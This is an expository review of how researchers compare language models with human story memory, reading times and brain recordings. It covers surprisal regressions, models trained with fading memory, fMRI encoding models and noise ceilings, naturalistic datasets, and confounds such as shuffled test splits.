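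Recognition and recall both grew roughly in proportion to story length. By contrast, people recall a smaller share of a random word list as the list gets longer.

The researchers then put the clauses in a random order, which made the stories very hard to understand. Recall got much worse, but recognition hardly changed. Testing whether people recognize sentences from a story may therefore measure little about their comprehension, and recall is better evidence of it. The clauses that most people recalled also usually made a good summary when read together.

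When retelling the longest story, some people began to summarize several of its clauses in one. *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory* (Zhong, Can and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same group, added longer stories of up to 194 clauses and explained this summarizing with a mathematical model. The number of clauses in people's retellings grew more slowly than the number in the stories. This is compatible with the earlier result, which counted the story clauses a retelling covered rather than the clauses in the retelling itself.

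In the mathematical model, a person remembers a story as a tree. The whole story is at the top, and it divides into up to four parts, each of which divides into up to four smaller parts, and so on. When retelling the story, the person can go down only to the fourth level of the tree and uses one clause for each part there, or for any part higher up that doesn't divide further. Both limits come from estimates that working memory holds about four items. The longest possible retelling therefore has

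$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

clauses, however long the story is. Zhong and colleagues did not adjust either limit to fit the data, and the predictions were still close to the average length of real retellings.

The figure of 64 clauses shouldn't be taken literally for a novel, which is far longer than anything in the experiments and which readers have days to think about. But if it were roughly right, and a retelling drew on half of the 5,000 or so sentences in a typical novel, each clause would have to summarise about 39 sentences. That would be a serious problem for automatic scoring, because Zhong and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which parts of a story an abstract clause referred to, and so did two language models. For example, "Everyone in the village had a secret" might be the most perceptive clause in a retelling of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, but it doesn't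 match any particular event.

### Predicting how long people look at a word

Researchers can measure reading time for every word without interrupting the reader to ask about the story. In eye-tracking experiments, a camera records how long the reader's eyes rest on each word. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal the next word, and a computer records the time between presses.

People tend to slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers use a language model to estimate how unexpected a word is by calculating its surprisal:

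$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $P$ is the probability the language model gives to word $w_t$, given the words before it. If a model gives "putty" a probability of 1/4 after "She filled the crack with", the surprisal of "putty" is 2 bits. If it gives "butter" a probability of 1/1,024, the surprisal of "butter" is 10 bits.

Readers also spend longer on long words and rare words, which tend to have high surprisal. Researchers therefore fit a regression such as

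$$\text{time}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{length}_t + \beta_2\,\text{frequency}_t + \beta_3\,s(w_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

and check whether it fits better than one without surprisal. If $\beta_3$ were 3 milliseconds per bit, "butter" would take 24 milliseconds longer than "putty" because of its surprisal alone. Real analyses also include the length and frequency of the preceding words, because a difficult word can slow people down for a word or two afterwards, and they allow for differences between readers. The measure of a language model's success is the increase in log-likelihood, meaning how much more probable the recorded times become when the regression includes its surprisal.

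The Ghent Eye-Tracking Corpus, or GECO, has reading times for an entire novel. Uschi Cop and colleagues at Ghent University published it in 2017. Fourteen English speakers read all of Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* in paragraphs on a screen. Another 19 people, who spoke Dutch and English, read half of the book in each language.

GECO can be used to test whether earlier parts of a novel help to predict reading times. Researchers could calculate the surprisal of each word twice, once from the current paragraph alone and once from all the preceding text, and compare how well each predicts the times. The earlier text would probably help a little, if only because of names. A language model given just one paragraph might assign "Inglethorp" a very high surprisal, while a reader halfway through the book has seen the name hundreds of times. An improvement of this kind would show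 that readers remember who is in the story, but not that they follow the plot.

Indirect evidence also suggests that distant text adds little on average. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, describe earlier studies in which language models predicted reading times better when they had imperfect memory or gave more weight to recent words. But an average over a whole novel could hide a large effect in a few places, such as the chapter in which Poirot explains the murder.

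Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is given the preceding text, which is only a small part of understanding a story. An unusual adjective can have high surprisal without changing the plot, while an ordinary phrase like "the next morning" can start a new scene. *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023) used GPT-2 and three stories to compare surprisal with Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the model's predictions change. Listeners' event boundaries were associated with Bayesian surprise but not with high surprisal. This may be a problem for the episode-based model EM-LLM, which starts a new episode wherever it fails to predict the next word.

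Researchers can also measure surprise for whole events. In *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses* (2025), a language model predicted how two stories would continue, and the researchers measured how much the representation of its prediction differed from that of the actual text. People tended to rate events as more surprising when this difference was larger. Surprise at events is closer to what makes a detective story work, but a reader can be surprised by a solution without understanding why it is right.

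### Making language models forget

People soon forget the wording of a text while a language model retains it, which can distort comparisons between the model's predictions and human reading times. A language model predicts a repeated passage almost perfectly, unlike a person. Thamma and Heilbron describe a 2023 study that reduced this difference by making GPT-2's memory fade.

Most such studies added forgetting to a language model that had already learned with perfect memory. Thamma and Heilbron trained small models with forgetting from the start, on 10 million or 100 million words of mostly speech and text suitable for children. They multiplied each attention weight between two tokens by a retention value that depends on the distance $d$ between them:

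$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < E \\ 1 - \left(\dfrac{d - E + 1}{n - E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & \text{if } E \le d < n \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the context window, $\alpha$ sets how steeply memory fades, $e$ is Euler's number, and $E$ is the size of a buffer in which memory stays perfect. With a window of 105 tokens, a buffer of 5 and $\alpha = 2$, the retention value is 0.57 just beyond the buffer, 0.35 at a distance of 14 tokens and 0.12 at 54.

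Without the buffer, forgetting made the models worse at predicting text. Models that forgot but had a buffer of about three to seven words did better than models with perfect memory, both at predicting text and at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This supports an old idea in psychology that a limited memory helps people learn a language because it makes them look for general patterns instead of storing exact words.

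But the same models became worse at predicting human reading times, for both short stories and news articles. Thamma and Heilbron expected the opposite, and existing explanations of why better language models sometimes predict reading times worse could not account for the result. Making a language model's memory more human in one respect evidently doesn't guarantee more human reading behaviour.

This kind of forgetting also differs from readers' forgetting because it depends only on distance. It weakens access to a vital clue as much as to a remark about the weather in the same sentence. Readers lose the wording of both but may remember the clue for the rest of the book.

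In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people and nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ten memory tasks. Two of the tasks used short stories. In one, participants retold a story as fully as they could, and in the other they answered questions about the order of events. With ordinary instructions, the language models had nearly perfect memory on every task. Telling them to imitate people with limited memory made many of them more human-like at retelling stories, but had little consistent effect on most other tasks.

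The researchers then allowed each language model to write only four notes while it read, and removed the original text before asking questions. A note could summarise any amount of text, so the model could keep the main points of a story but usually not its wording. The researchers measured human-likeness by how closely the spread of the model's scores matched the spread of people's scores. The notes made the models much more human-like on simple tasks, such as remembering digits, but results for questions about stories varied between models.

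Wang and colleagues found that the notes did not always produce human-like patterns of forgetting, even when they brought the scores closer together. A more detailed comparison would need many human retellings of the same story, and *The "Naturalistic Free Recall" dataset* has retellings of four stories from hundreds of people.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict which versions of a document would help students answer questions about it from memory. The versions differed in reading level, repetition and the amount of irrelevant material. Unmodified frontier models predicted that students would answer every question correctly. The models with the most human-like memory were better at predicting which versions would help, but still made many mistakes.

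## How the match between a model and the brain is measured

Researchers usually use regression to compare a language model with brain activity recorded continuously while a person reads or listens. An fMRI image contains tens of thousands of measurements, one for each voxel, and one layer of a language model has thousands of numbers for every word. The regression estimates how those numbers relate to each voxel, which isn't known in advance.

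LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, published brain recordings and the code for this regression. Eight people listened in a scanner to stories from *The Moth*, a podcast of true personal stories. Most stories lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used the recordings of seven of these people to study the language model LLaMA2-7B. Their analysis is a good example of the usual method.

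### From a story to a predicted scan

The researchers give the language model a transcript and save one layer's representation of each word. Kolling and Toneva used layer 15 of 32 because middle layers usually predict brain activity best. This layer represents a word as a list of 4,096 numbers. For each word, they gave the model the preceding 256 to 512 words as context.

Storytellers on *The Moth* say about six words in the two seconds the scanner takes to make one image, so the researchers have to combine the lists for individual words into one list per scan. LeBel and colleagues use a Lanczos filter, a weighted sum in which the words closest to the time of a scan count most. If they averaged the words in each two-second interval instead, two words a few milliseconds apart might end up in different averages. Using a weighted sum assumes that the brain's response to a passage is the sum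 of its responses to single words. This is less restrictive than it seems, because the representation of each word already reflects the words before it.

The blood response is slow, so the researchers also give the regression several delayed copies of the lists. If $s_t$ is the list for time $t$ in seconds, the regression predicts the scan at time $t$ from

$$x_t = [\,s_{t-2},\; s_{t-4},\; s_{t-6},\; s_{t-8}\,]$$

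If a storyteller says that a boat is leaking 20 seconds into a recording, those words can affect the predictions for the scans at 22, 24, 26 and 28 seconds. The regression learns how much each delay matters in each voxel. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) mainly used one fixed curve for the blood response instead. This requires fewer weights but assumes the response has the same shape throughout the brain.

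With four delays, $x_t$ contains 16,384 numbers. Kolling and Toneva fitted their regressions on nine stories, or roughly 3,500 scans. An ordinary regression with more weights than scans can fit the recordings perfectly, including the noise, and then do badly on a new story. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. For voxel $v$, it finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(y_{t,v} - x_t \cdot w_v\right)^2 + \lambda_v \sum_k w_{k,v}^2$$

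Here $y_{t,v}$ is the recorded activity of the voxel at time $t$, $w_v$ is its list of weights, $w_{k,v}$ is the weight for the $k$-th number in $x_t$, and $\lambda_v$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$w_v = (X^\top X + \lambda_v I)^{-1} X^\top y_v$$

where the rows of the matrix $X$ are the lists $x_t$, $y_v$ is the voxel's activity over all the scans, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If there were only one feature, with $X^\top X = 100$ and $X^\top y_v = 50$, its weight would be 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with $\lambda_v = 100$.

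Researchers choose $\lambda_v$ by trying several values on the training stories. They fit the regression with each value on part of the data and keep the value whose fit best predicts the rest. Yang and colleagues tried ten values between 0.001 and 100 million.

The researchers then use the weights to predict the voxel's activity during a story they left out of the fitting. The prediction for each scan is $\hat{y}_{t,v} = x_t \cdot w_v$, and the voxel's brain score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity:

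$$r_v = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y}_v, y_v)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\hat{y}_v)\,\text{Var}(y_v)}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the prediction rises and falls in exact proportion to the recording, and 0 means no linear relationship. The size of the changes doesn't affect the score, so a prediction whose rises and falls are all a tenth as large as they should be can still score 1. How researchers choose the left-out text can also change the score a lot.

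Most brain scores are small. Across the voxels that Kolling and Toneva analysed, LLaMA2-7B explained 3.9% of the variance on average, a correlation of about 0.2. Researchers therefore have to check that the scores are better than chance. LeBel and colleagues cut the real recording into blocks of ten scans, shuffle the blocks and recalculate the correlation many times. They keep the blocks whole because neighbouring scans resemble each other, and shuffling single scans would make chance correlations look too weak. They also correct for the number of voxels, because about 4,000 out of 80,000 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

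According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), if an encoding model predicts activity in part of the brain, researchers may conclude that some, but not necessarily all, of the information in the model's features is also present there. For example, a voxel might respond only to how often a story mentions people, and a regression could still predict its activity from the 4,096 numbers in a layer of LLaMA2-7B.

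### How high a score could be

No model can predict the random noise in a recording, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach in a given voxel. To estimate it, LeBel and colleagues played one ten-minute story, "Where There's Smoke", in each of five scanning sessions. Activity that recurs each time a person hears the story is probably a response to it, and researchers treat the rest as noise.

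If $r_{\text{half}}$ is the correlation between the average activity in one half of the repetitions and in the other half, the noise ceiling and the normalised score are

$$r_{\text{max}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + 1/|r_{\text{half}}|}}, \qquad r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r_v}{\max(r_{\text{max}},\, 0.3)}$$

If the two halves of a voxel's data correlate at only 0.087, the ceiling is 0.40. The ceiling is much higher than the correlation because a perfect prediction, unlike either half, contains no noise. A language model that predicts this voxel with a raw correlation of 0.12 has a normalised score of 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30.

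The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the language model explains 1.4% of the voxel's variance, while a perfect model would explain 16%. The language model therefore explains about 9% of the variance it could, not 30%.

The 0.3 in the formula prevents inflated scores in very noisy voxels. If a voxel had a ceiling of 0.05 and a raw correlation of 0.06, dividing by the ceiling would give an impossible score of 1.2. Dividing by the minimum of 0.3 instead gives 0.2.

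Repetition is a problem for stories with surprising endings. By the fifth session, LeBel's participants knew how "Where There's Smoke" ended, so any response that depended on not knowing the ending would have changed since the first hearing and counted as noise. Detective novels rely on such responses. Repetition is also impractical for long books, since few people would agree to hear a ten-hour novel five times.

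Researchers also differ in which voxels they include and how they combine them, so scores of 0.5 in one study and 0.1 in another may not reflect any difference between the language models. Kolling and Toneva left out voxels with a noise ceiling of 0.4 or less. Yang and colleagues averaged activity within 416 brain regions before any fitting.

In *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension*, Hari, Binhuraib and colleagues (2026) showed how much the grouping of brain activity can affect the measured match. They used LeBel's recordings and a small language model, Pythia-410m. They first used three of the stories to divide each person's brain activity into 100 components, or patterns that vary together. Their predictions for the components that best matched the language network had an average correlation of about 0.52. Predictions for individual voxels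 in the same network were far weaker, because voxels are noisy and often mix several processes.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares a model with the brain without fitting any weights. Researchers divide a story into passages and calculate how similar a language model's representations are for each pair. They do the same with the patterns of activity in a brain region and then correlate the two sets of similarities. Three scenes from the story of Marta's boat might give these values:

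| Pair of scenes | Similarity in the model | Similarity in the brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Marta hides the crack; Paul's boat leaks | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Paul's boat leaks; Hanna calls Paul a coward | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Marta hides the crack; Hanna calls Paul a coward | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The pairs are in the same order in both columns, so their rank correlation is 1, even though the brain similarities are all lower. The order of three pairs could easily match by chance, but a story with 100 passages has 4,950 pairs.

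Similarity analysis normally gives every number in the representation equal importance. Suppose that half of a layer's numbers vary with the plot just as a brain region's activity does, and the other half vary with spelling. An encoding model fitted with ridge regression could give the spelling numbers small weights and predict the region well, but in a similarity analysis the spelling numbers would make the match worse. Similarity analysis is therefore a better test of whether two representations are alike as a whole, while an encoding model is a better test of whether the language model contains the information that the brain region uses.

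The two approaches can give quite different impressions of the same language model. Yang and colleagues compared the layers of a multilingual version of BERT, an older language model that uses the words on both sides of each word. They used centred kernel alignment, another measure of similarity between representations. Layers that were further apart had less similar representations, but most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted activity in most brain regions. A model's representation can evidently change a lot without much effect on its brain score.

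### Comparing listeners with one another

Inter-subject correlation doesn't involve a language model at all. Researchers play the same story to $N$ people and correlate the activity of one person's brain region with the average activity of that region in everyone else:

$$\text{ISC}_i = \text{corr}\!\left(y_i,\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_j\right)$$

If the correlation between different people's responses in a brain region is high, the region responds to something in the story in much the same way in each of them. It doesn't show whether that something is the speaker's loudness or the plot. The method also relies on corresponding places in different brains doing the same thing at the same moment.

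Inter-subject correlation can also serve as a kind of noise ceiling. Each person has to hear the story only once, so it is much more practical for a novel than a ceiling based on repeated listening. It isn't a strict upper limit, though, because a regression fitted to one person may predict responses that other people don't share.

Some of those individual responses may be important. If half the listeners suspected the doctor and half suspected the butler, a brain region that tracked their suspicions could have a low inter-subject correlation. The region would look noisy even if it responded consistently within each person.

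### What one set of features adds to another

Variance partitioning tests whether two sets of features predict the same part of the brain's activity. Kolling and Toneva used it to compare LLaMA2-7B with SCRIBE, which gives each meaningful word 65 scores, such as how strongly it relates to the body, music or fear. Four language models produced the scores from the word and ten tokens of context.

The researchers fitted one regression on LLaMA2-7B's representations ($L$), one on the SCRIBE scores ($S$), and one on both together ($L+S$). They squared each held-out correlation to get the share of variance explained, and calculated

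$$U_L = r_{L+S}^2 - r_S^2, \qquad U_S = r_{L+S}^2 - r_L^2, \qquad C = r_L^2 + r_S^2 - r_{L+S}^2$$

Here $U_L$ is the variance that only LLaMA2-7B explains, $U_S$ is the variance that only SCRIBE explains, and $C$ is the variance that either can explain. Across the whole brain, LLaMA2-7B explained 0.039 and SCRIBE 0.028. The two together explained only slightly more than LLaMA2-7B did alone, which gives:

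| Part of the explained variance | Value | Share of LLaMA2-7B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.028 | 71% |
| LLaMA2-7B only | 0.011 | 29% |
| SCRIBE only | 0.0007 | not part of it |

About 71% of the brain activity that LLaMA2-7B explained could also be predicted from 65 properties of words, scored with only ten tokens of context. This part is poor evidence that the model was following the story. The other 29% might reflect LLaMA2-7B's longer context, but it might also reflect grammar or anything else the SCRIBE scores leave out.

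Kolling and Toneva also removed properties from SCRIBE to see which ones accounted for the overlap. Removing any single property reduced the shared variance by at most about 3%. Removing 20 properties at once reduced it by 27%, although their separate effects added up to only 17%. Many properties carry some of the same information, so when one is missing, others can partly replace it. Two of the four language models that scored the words were also from the Llama family, so some of the overlap may come from tendencies that these models share.

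Variance partitioning can give misleading results if the combined regression overfits. The combined regression has more weights than either separate regression and can predict brain responses to new text less accurately than one of them, which makes a "unique" share negative. Yang and colleagues compared BERT's last layer with its context-free word representations using banded ridge regression, which applies a separate penalty to each set of features.

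Variance partitioning is the most useful of these methods for studying long stories because researchers can choose the comparison to suit the question. For example, they could test whether activity in a brain region reflects what each character in a mystery knows. They would score each scene for the characters' knowledge, then check whether the scores explain activity that a language model's representations of single sentences do not. This would require brain recordings of people following a mystery long enough for the characters' knowledge to change.

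### The recordings

Most researchers reuse public brain recordings, so the stories participants heard limit what researchers can learn. Narratives, an fMRI collection from Princeton University, has the most participants. Together, its 345 participants heard 27 spoken stories, including "Pieman", but each listened for only about 27 minutes on average.

Several groups have used *The Little Prince*. Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022), in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*, scanned 49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and 28 French speakers while they heard the entire book in their own language. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, added MEG recordings of 58 French speakers who listened to the book and 46 who read it. The listening recordings are open to anyone, in nine segments of about ten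 minutes each, according to PNPL's *Pallier 2025 (LittlePrince Listen)*. Momenian, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Le Petit Prince Hong Kong*, recorded older Cantonese speakers. *ChineseEEG-2* (2025) contains scalp-electrode recordings made with the complete book in Chinese and parts of a Chinese children's novel.

Researchers have often used Sherlock Holmes stories for long recordings of a few people. Armeni, Güçlü and colleagues (2022), in *A 10-hour within-participant magnetoencephalography narrative dataset to test models of language comprehension*, recorded three people for ten one-hour sessions each. The participants heard ten stories from *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, according to *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024). *LibriBrain* (2025) used MEG to record one person listening to audiobooks of the first seven Sherlock Holmes books for more than 50 hours. In 2026, Mantegna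 and colleagues added recordings of the same person listening to the last two Sherlock Holmes books, podcasts and unconnected sentences, bringing the total to about 80 hours.

The longest fMRI recordings of people listening to speech are from *Cephalonauts One* (Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2026). Three French speakers each heard 30 hours of a radio podcast about ordinary people's lives.

| Recordings | Method | People | Most hours per person | Longest single story |
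|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives | fMRI | 345 | 2 | 56 minutes |
| LeBel and colleagues, main set | fMRI | 8 | 6 | 17 minutes |
| Collas and colleagues | fMRI | 3 | 30 | about 30 minutes |
| Li and colleagues, *The Little Prince* | fMRI | 112 | 1.7 | 99 minutes |
| d’Ascoli and colleagues, *The Little Prince* heard | MEG | 58 | 1.7 | about 100 minutes |
| d’Ascoli and colleagues, *The Little Prince* read | MEG | 46 | 1.5 | 90 minutes |
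| Armeni and colleagues | MEG | 3 | 10 | about 1 hour |
| *LibriBrain* | MEG | 1 | 52 | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| Mantegna and colleagues | MEG | 33 | 80 | 6 hours 10 minutes |

A 90,000-word novel takes roughly ten hours to read aloud. *The Little Prince* is a complete book, but its English audiobook has only 15,376 words (*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, 2025), about a sixth as many. LeBel's main set has nearly 79,000 words, counting repetitions, but they come from 27 unconnected stories, so participants didn't have to remember one story to understand the next.

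Even the Sherlock Holmes recordings contain less long narrative than their length suggests, because five of the nine books are collections of short stories. The four novels last about 21 hours in total, and the longest, *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, lasts 6 hours and 10 minutes. Only the main listener heard them in a way quite like how people read novels, with three to five chapters per visit and at least a day, sometimes several weeks, between visits.

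Mantegna and colleagues' other 32 participants heard only chapters 11 and 12 of the 14 in *A Study in Scarlet*. Their recordings can help with decoding words, but can't be used to study how someone follows that novel from the beginning.

The whole-book recordings all use famous books, whose plots language models have probably learned in training. A model's representation of a character in the first chapter may therefore already reflect how the story ends, which a first-time listener can't know.

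*ARENA Language dataset* (Iaia, 2026) describes a project at Goethe University Frankfurt that is recording eight people with both MEG and fMRI. Over 31 sessions, the participants do several language tasks, including listening to an entire audiobook.

### Many people or many hours

Researchers usually fit a separate encoding model for each person because brains are arranged differently. Each person must therefore provide enough data to fit a regression with thousands of weights. LeBel and colleagues fitted models on increasing numbers of stories, using simpler features with 985 numbers per word. With more stories, predictions improved and the weights became more stable, although average accuracy had nearly levelled off by the end of the main set. Three participants also heard more than 50 extra stories, for a total of about 16 hours each.

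Much of the other evidence that longer recordings help comes from decoding, the reverse task of identifying words or speech from brain activity. Collas and colleagues found that decoding kept improving up to 30 hours of recording per person. When d'Ascoli and colleagues compared nine sets of recordings from 723 people, accuracy had no consistent relationship with the total amount of data, but it rose slightly with the amount per person. They recommend recording fewer people for longer when the budget is fixed, but warn that the sets differed in many other ways, such as language and type of text.

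Long recordings of one person can also improve decoding for other people. Mantegna and colleagues trained a decoder on the 32 people with about 40 minutes of data each. Adding the main listener's 80 hours raised its accuracy for those 32 people by about 15 percentage points.

These results don't settle what is best for studying comprehension. Most people hear the same words in a sentence, so a decoder can learn a lot about everyone from one person's data, but people differ much more in whom they suspect, what they remember and how they interpret an ending. With only one listener, researchers can't tell which responses to *The Hound of the Baskervilles* are typical.

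Small groups also limit statistical tests across participants. Kolling and Toneva tested whether effects had the same direction across participants. With seven people, the lowest possible p-value was $1/2^7$, or about 0.008, which required the same direction in all seven. With three people, the lowest would be $1/2^3$, or 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers with three participants therefore have to establish an effect within each person and treat the others as replications.

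Recording many people with a whole novel would be expensive. Collas and colleagues paid participants €80 for a session with about 75 minutes of scanning. At that rate, a ten-hour novel would take eight sessions and cost €640 per person. For 50 people, it would take 500 hours of scanning and cost €32,000, not including the cost of the scanner. Some countries also limit scanning time per visit. French participants in the *Little Prince* study could spend no more than an hour and a half in the scanner, so Li and colleagues had to split even this short book into two sessions.

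Reading can be faster than listening, but scanners make it unnatural. In the MEG study of *The Little Prince*, a new word appeared every 300 milliseconds in the middle of the screen to prevent eye movements. Participants couldn't slow down at a difficult sentence or look back at an earlier one, as people reading a detective novel often want to.

### Checks on comprehension

Researchers who make these recordings usually ask participants a few questions to check that they were paying attention. In the *Little Prince* fMRI study, English and Chinese speakers answered four multiple-choice questions after each of nine sections, including one about why the little prince was difficult to talk to. Collas and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write three questions for each 15-minute recording, each with three possible answers. LeBel and colleagues told their participants just to listen.

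Mantegna and colleagues asked their main listener only one question per Sherlock Holmes chapter, but five about each podcast, covering details, the order of events and the overall meaning. The 32 other listeners got five questions per chapter, with four options each. One was about what Jefferson Hope takes from Lucy Ferrier after her death, which a listener could probably answer from a single passage.

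Such questions can show that a participant was awake and following the current section, but someone who had forgotten the earlier chapters could still answer many of them.

Scores on the *Little Prince* questions also vary too little to show whether a language model better matches the brains of participants who understood the book better. English speakers got 89.5% right on average and Chinese speakers got 86.4%, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.7 percentage points, or about one question in 36. The researchers recorded the French participants' answers on paper and later couldn't find them.

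## What else can produce a high brain score

Researchers have often taken a high brain score as a sign that a language model processes text much as people do. For a story, the argument goes like this:

1. The model's representations predict a listener's brain activity during the story.
2. The activity they predict comes from the listener's comprehension of the story.
3. Therefore, the model represents the story as the brain does.

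Step 1 can be wrong if the test reveals some of the answers. Step 2 can be wrong because a listener's brain also responds to things like how fast the narrator speaks, and a model's representations contain information about those too. Even if both steps are right, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a regression can predict well from a small part of what the model represents.

### Test data with neighbours in the training data

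Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Researchers therefore need to test a regression on a whole passage or story that they left out of the training data. If they instead pick single test moments at random, which is called a shuffled split, most of those moments have close neighbours in the training data.

Suppose that a person reads two passages of four sentences each, and one voxel responds like this:

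| Sentence | Passage on beekeeping | Passage on castles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Researchers hold out sentence 3 on beekeeping and sentence 2 on castles. Somebody who couldn't read could estimate each missing value by averaging the other three in its passage. The estimates would be 0.87 and −0.5, close to the true values of 1.0 and −0.5. This wouldn't work if the researchers held out the whole beekeeping passage.

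Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, used the trick as a baseline. The baseline gives similar lists of numbers to sentences from the same passage and unrelated lists to sentences from different passages, and it contains no information about the words. They compared it with GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on three sets of recordings from an influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues. GPT2-XL had predicted brain activity best of the 43 models in that study.

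With shuffled splits, the baseline beat GPT2-XL on the main set of fMRI recordings, made while people read short passages. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. On fMRI recordings of five people listening to stories, it explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

Shuffled splits raise some layers' scores more than others. With shuffled splits, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL best predicted brain responses to the passages. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages, the middle layers did best and the ranking of layers nearly reversed. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would probably have chosen one of the worse ones.

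The same group later extended the analysis to 44 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They retested the best-known claim of the 2021 study, that models better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken this as evidence that the brain itself relies on prediction to understand language. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, the relationship disappeared among models that take context into account.

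Hadidi and colleagues count the instruction-tuning study by Aw, Montariol and colleagues among those that used shuffled splits. The study found that instruction tuning raises brain alignment by 6.2% on average, but this result needs to be repeated with unshuffled splits before anyone relies on it.

The 2025 draft of the paper, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, concluded that interesting connections between models and brains on these recordings came largely from "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed that shuffled splits had undermined core results of the 2021 study, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. The published version is more careful. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one.

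Nastase also objected that the three sets of recordings are small and odd. One consists of isolated sentences, and the researchers analysed only the parts of the brain that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. That selection would include a voxel that responds equally strongly to every sentence, even though a model would have no variation to predict. Other studies have found the relationship with next-word prediction, including one that recorded 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG, and a smaller one in which each person listened to five hours of stories.

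Step 1 of the argument therefore still holds. GPT2-XL predicted brain activity better than the baseline even when the researchers held out whole passages, and results from longer recordings are much stronger. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) tested their regressions only on whole stories they had held out. For a story that participants heard ten times, the correlation between predicted and average recorded activity reached 0.82 in one person's best voxels.

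### Position, word rate and untrained models

A model can predict brain activity for uninteresting reasons even when whole passages are held out for testing. To look for such reasons, Feghhi and colleagues first predicted brain activity from two simple features, a sentence's position in its passage and its length in words. They then added a list of numbers for each word that is the same in every context, and after that the sense of each word and the structure of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of variance each regression explained in held-out passages.

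| Features in the regression | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| The above and fixed word lists | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| The above, word senses and sentence structure | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| All of the above and GPT2-XL | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.2 | 3.7 |

In the second experiment, position, length and fixed word lists predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL alone did. Adding GPT2-XL to all the other predictors improved the predictions by at most about half a percentage point.

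The simple features also explain why untrained models predict brain activity surprisingly well, even though their weights are random and they can't represent what a sentence means. Schrimpf and colleagues, who found this result, suggested that the transformer design itself might be brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues later found that sentence position and length accounted for at least 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained.

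A model with random weights can still carry information about a sentence's length and its position in the passage. One step in each layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average. The researchers added up the lists of numbers for all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences got larger totals. If each token contributed 0.1 on average, a 6-token sentence would total 0.6 and a 12-token sentence 1.2. GPT2-XL also adds a list of numbers to each token according to its place in the text. In an untrained model these lists are random, but they are the same for every passage, so the third sentences of different passages get somewhat similar totals.

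Hadidi and colleagues found much the same in the other recordings. In the recordings of people listening to stories, position and word rate (the number of words per scan) outperformed the language models and accounted for nearly all the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

This is strong evidence about these recordings, but weaker evidence about long stories. The story recordings came from only five people, and Feghhi and colleagues say that complex features might have a much larger advantage over simple ones in recordings with more data per person.

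Position in a text can also be a proxy for comprehension. In the ECoG recordings of people reading sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and earlier research linked this rise to building up the sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether position predicts the activity because the brain tracks position or because meaning accumulates. The problem is worse for a novel. If readers grow more suspicious of a character with every chapter, a regression that controls for position will remove part of the response to the plot.

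### A clock in the first 100 seconds

Drift in measured brain activity is a particular problem with long recordings. In the fMRI recordings that Antonello and colleagues used, three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. Activity in some voxels drifted up or down during the first minute or so of each scan. The researchers suggest that the scanner's signal may have been settling, that their method of removing slow trends may work badly at the edges of a scan, or that the brain may have been adapting.

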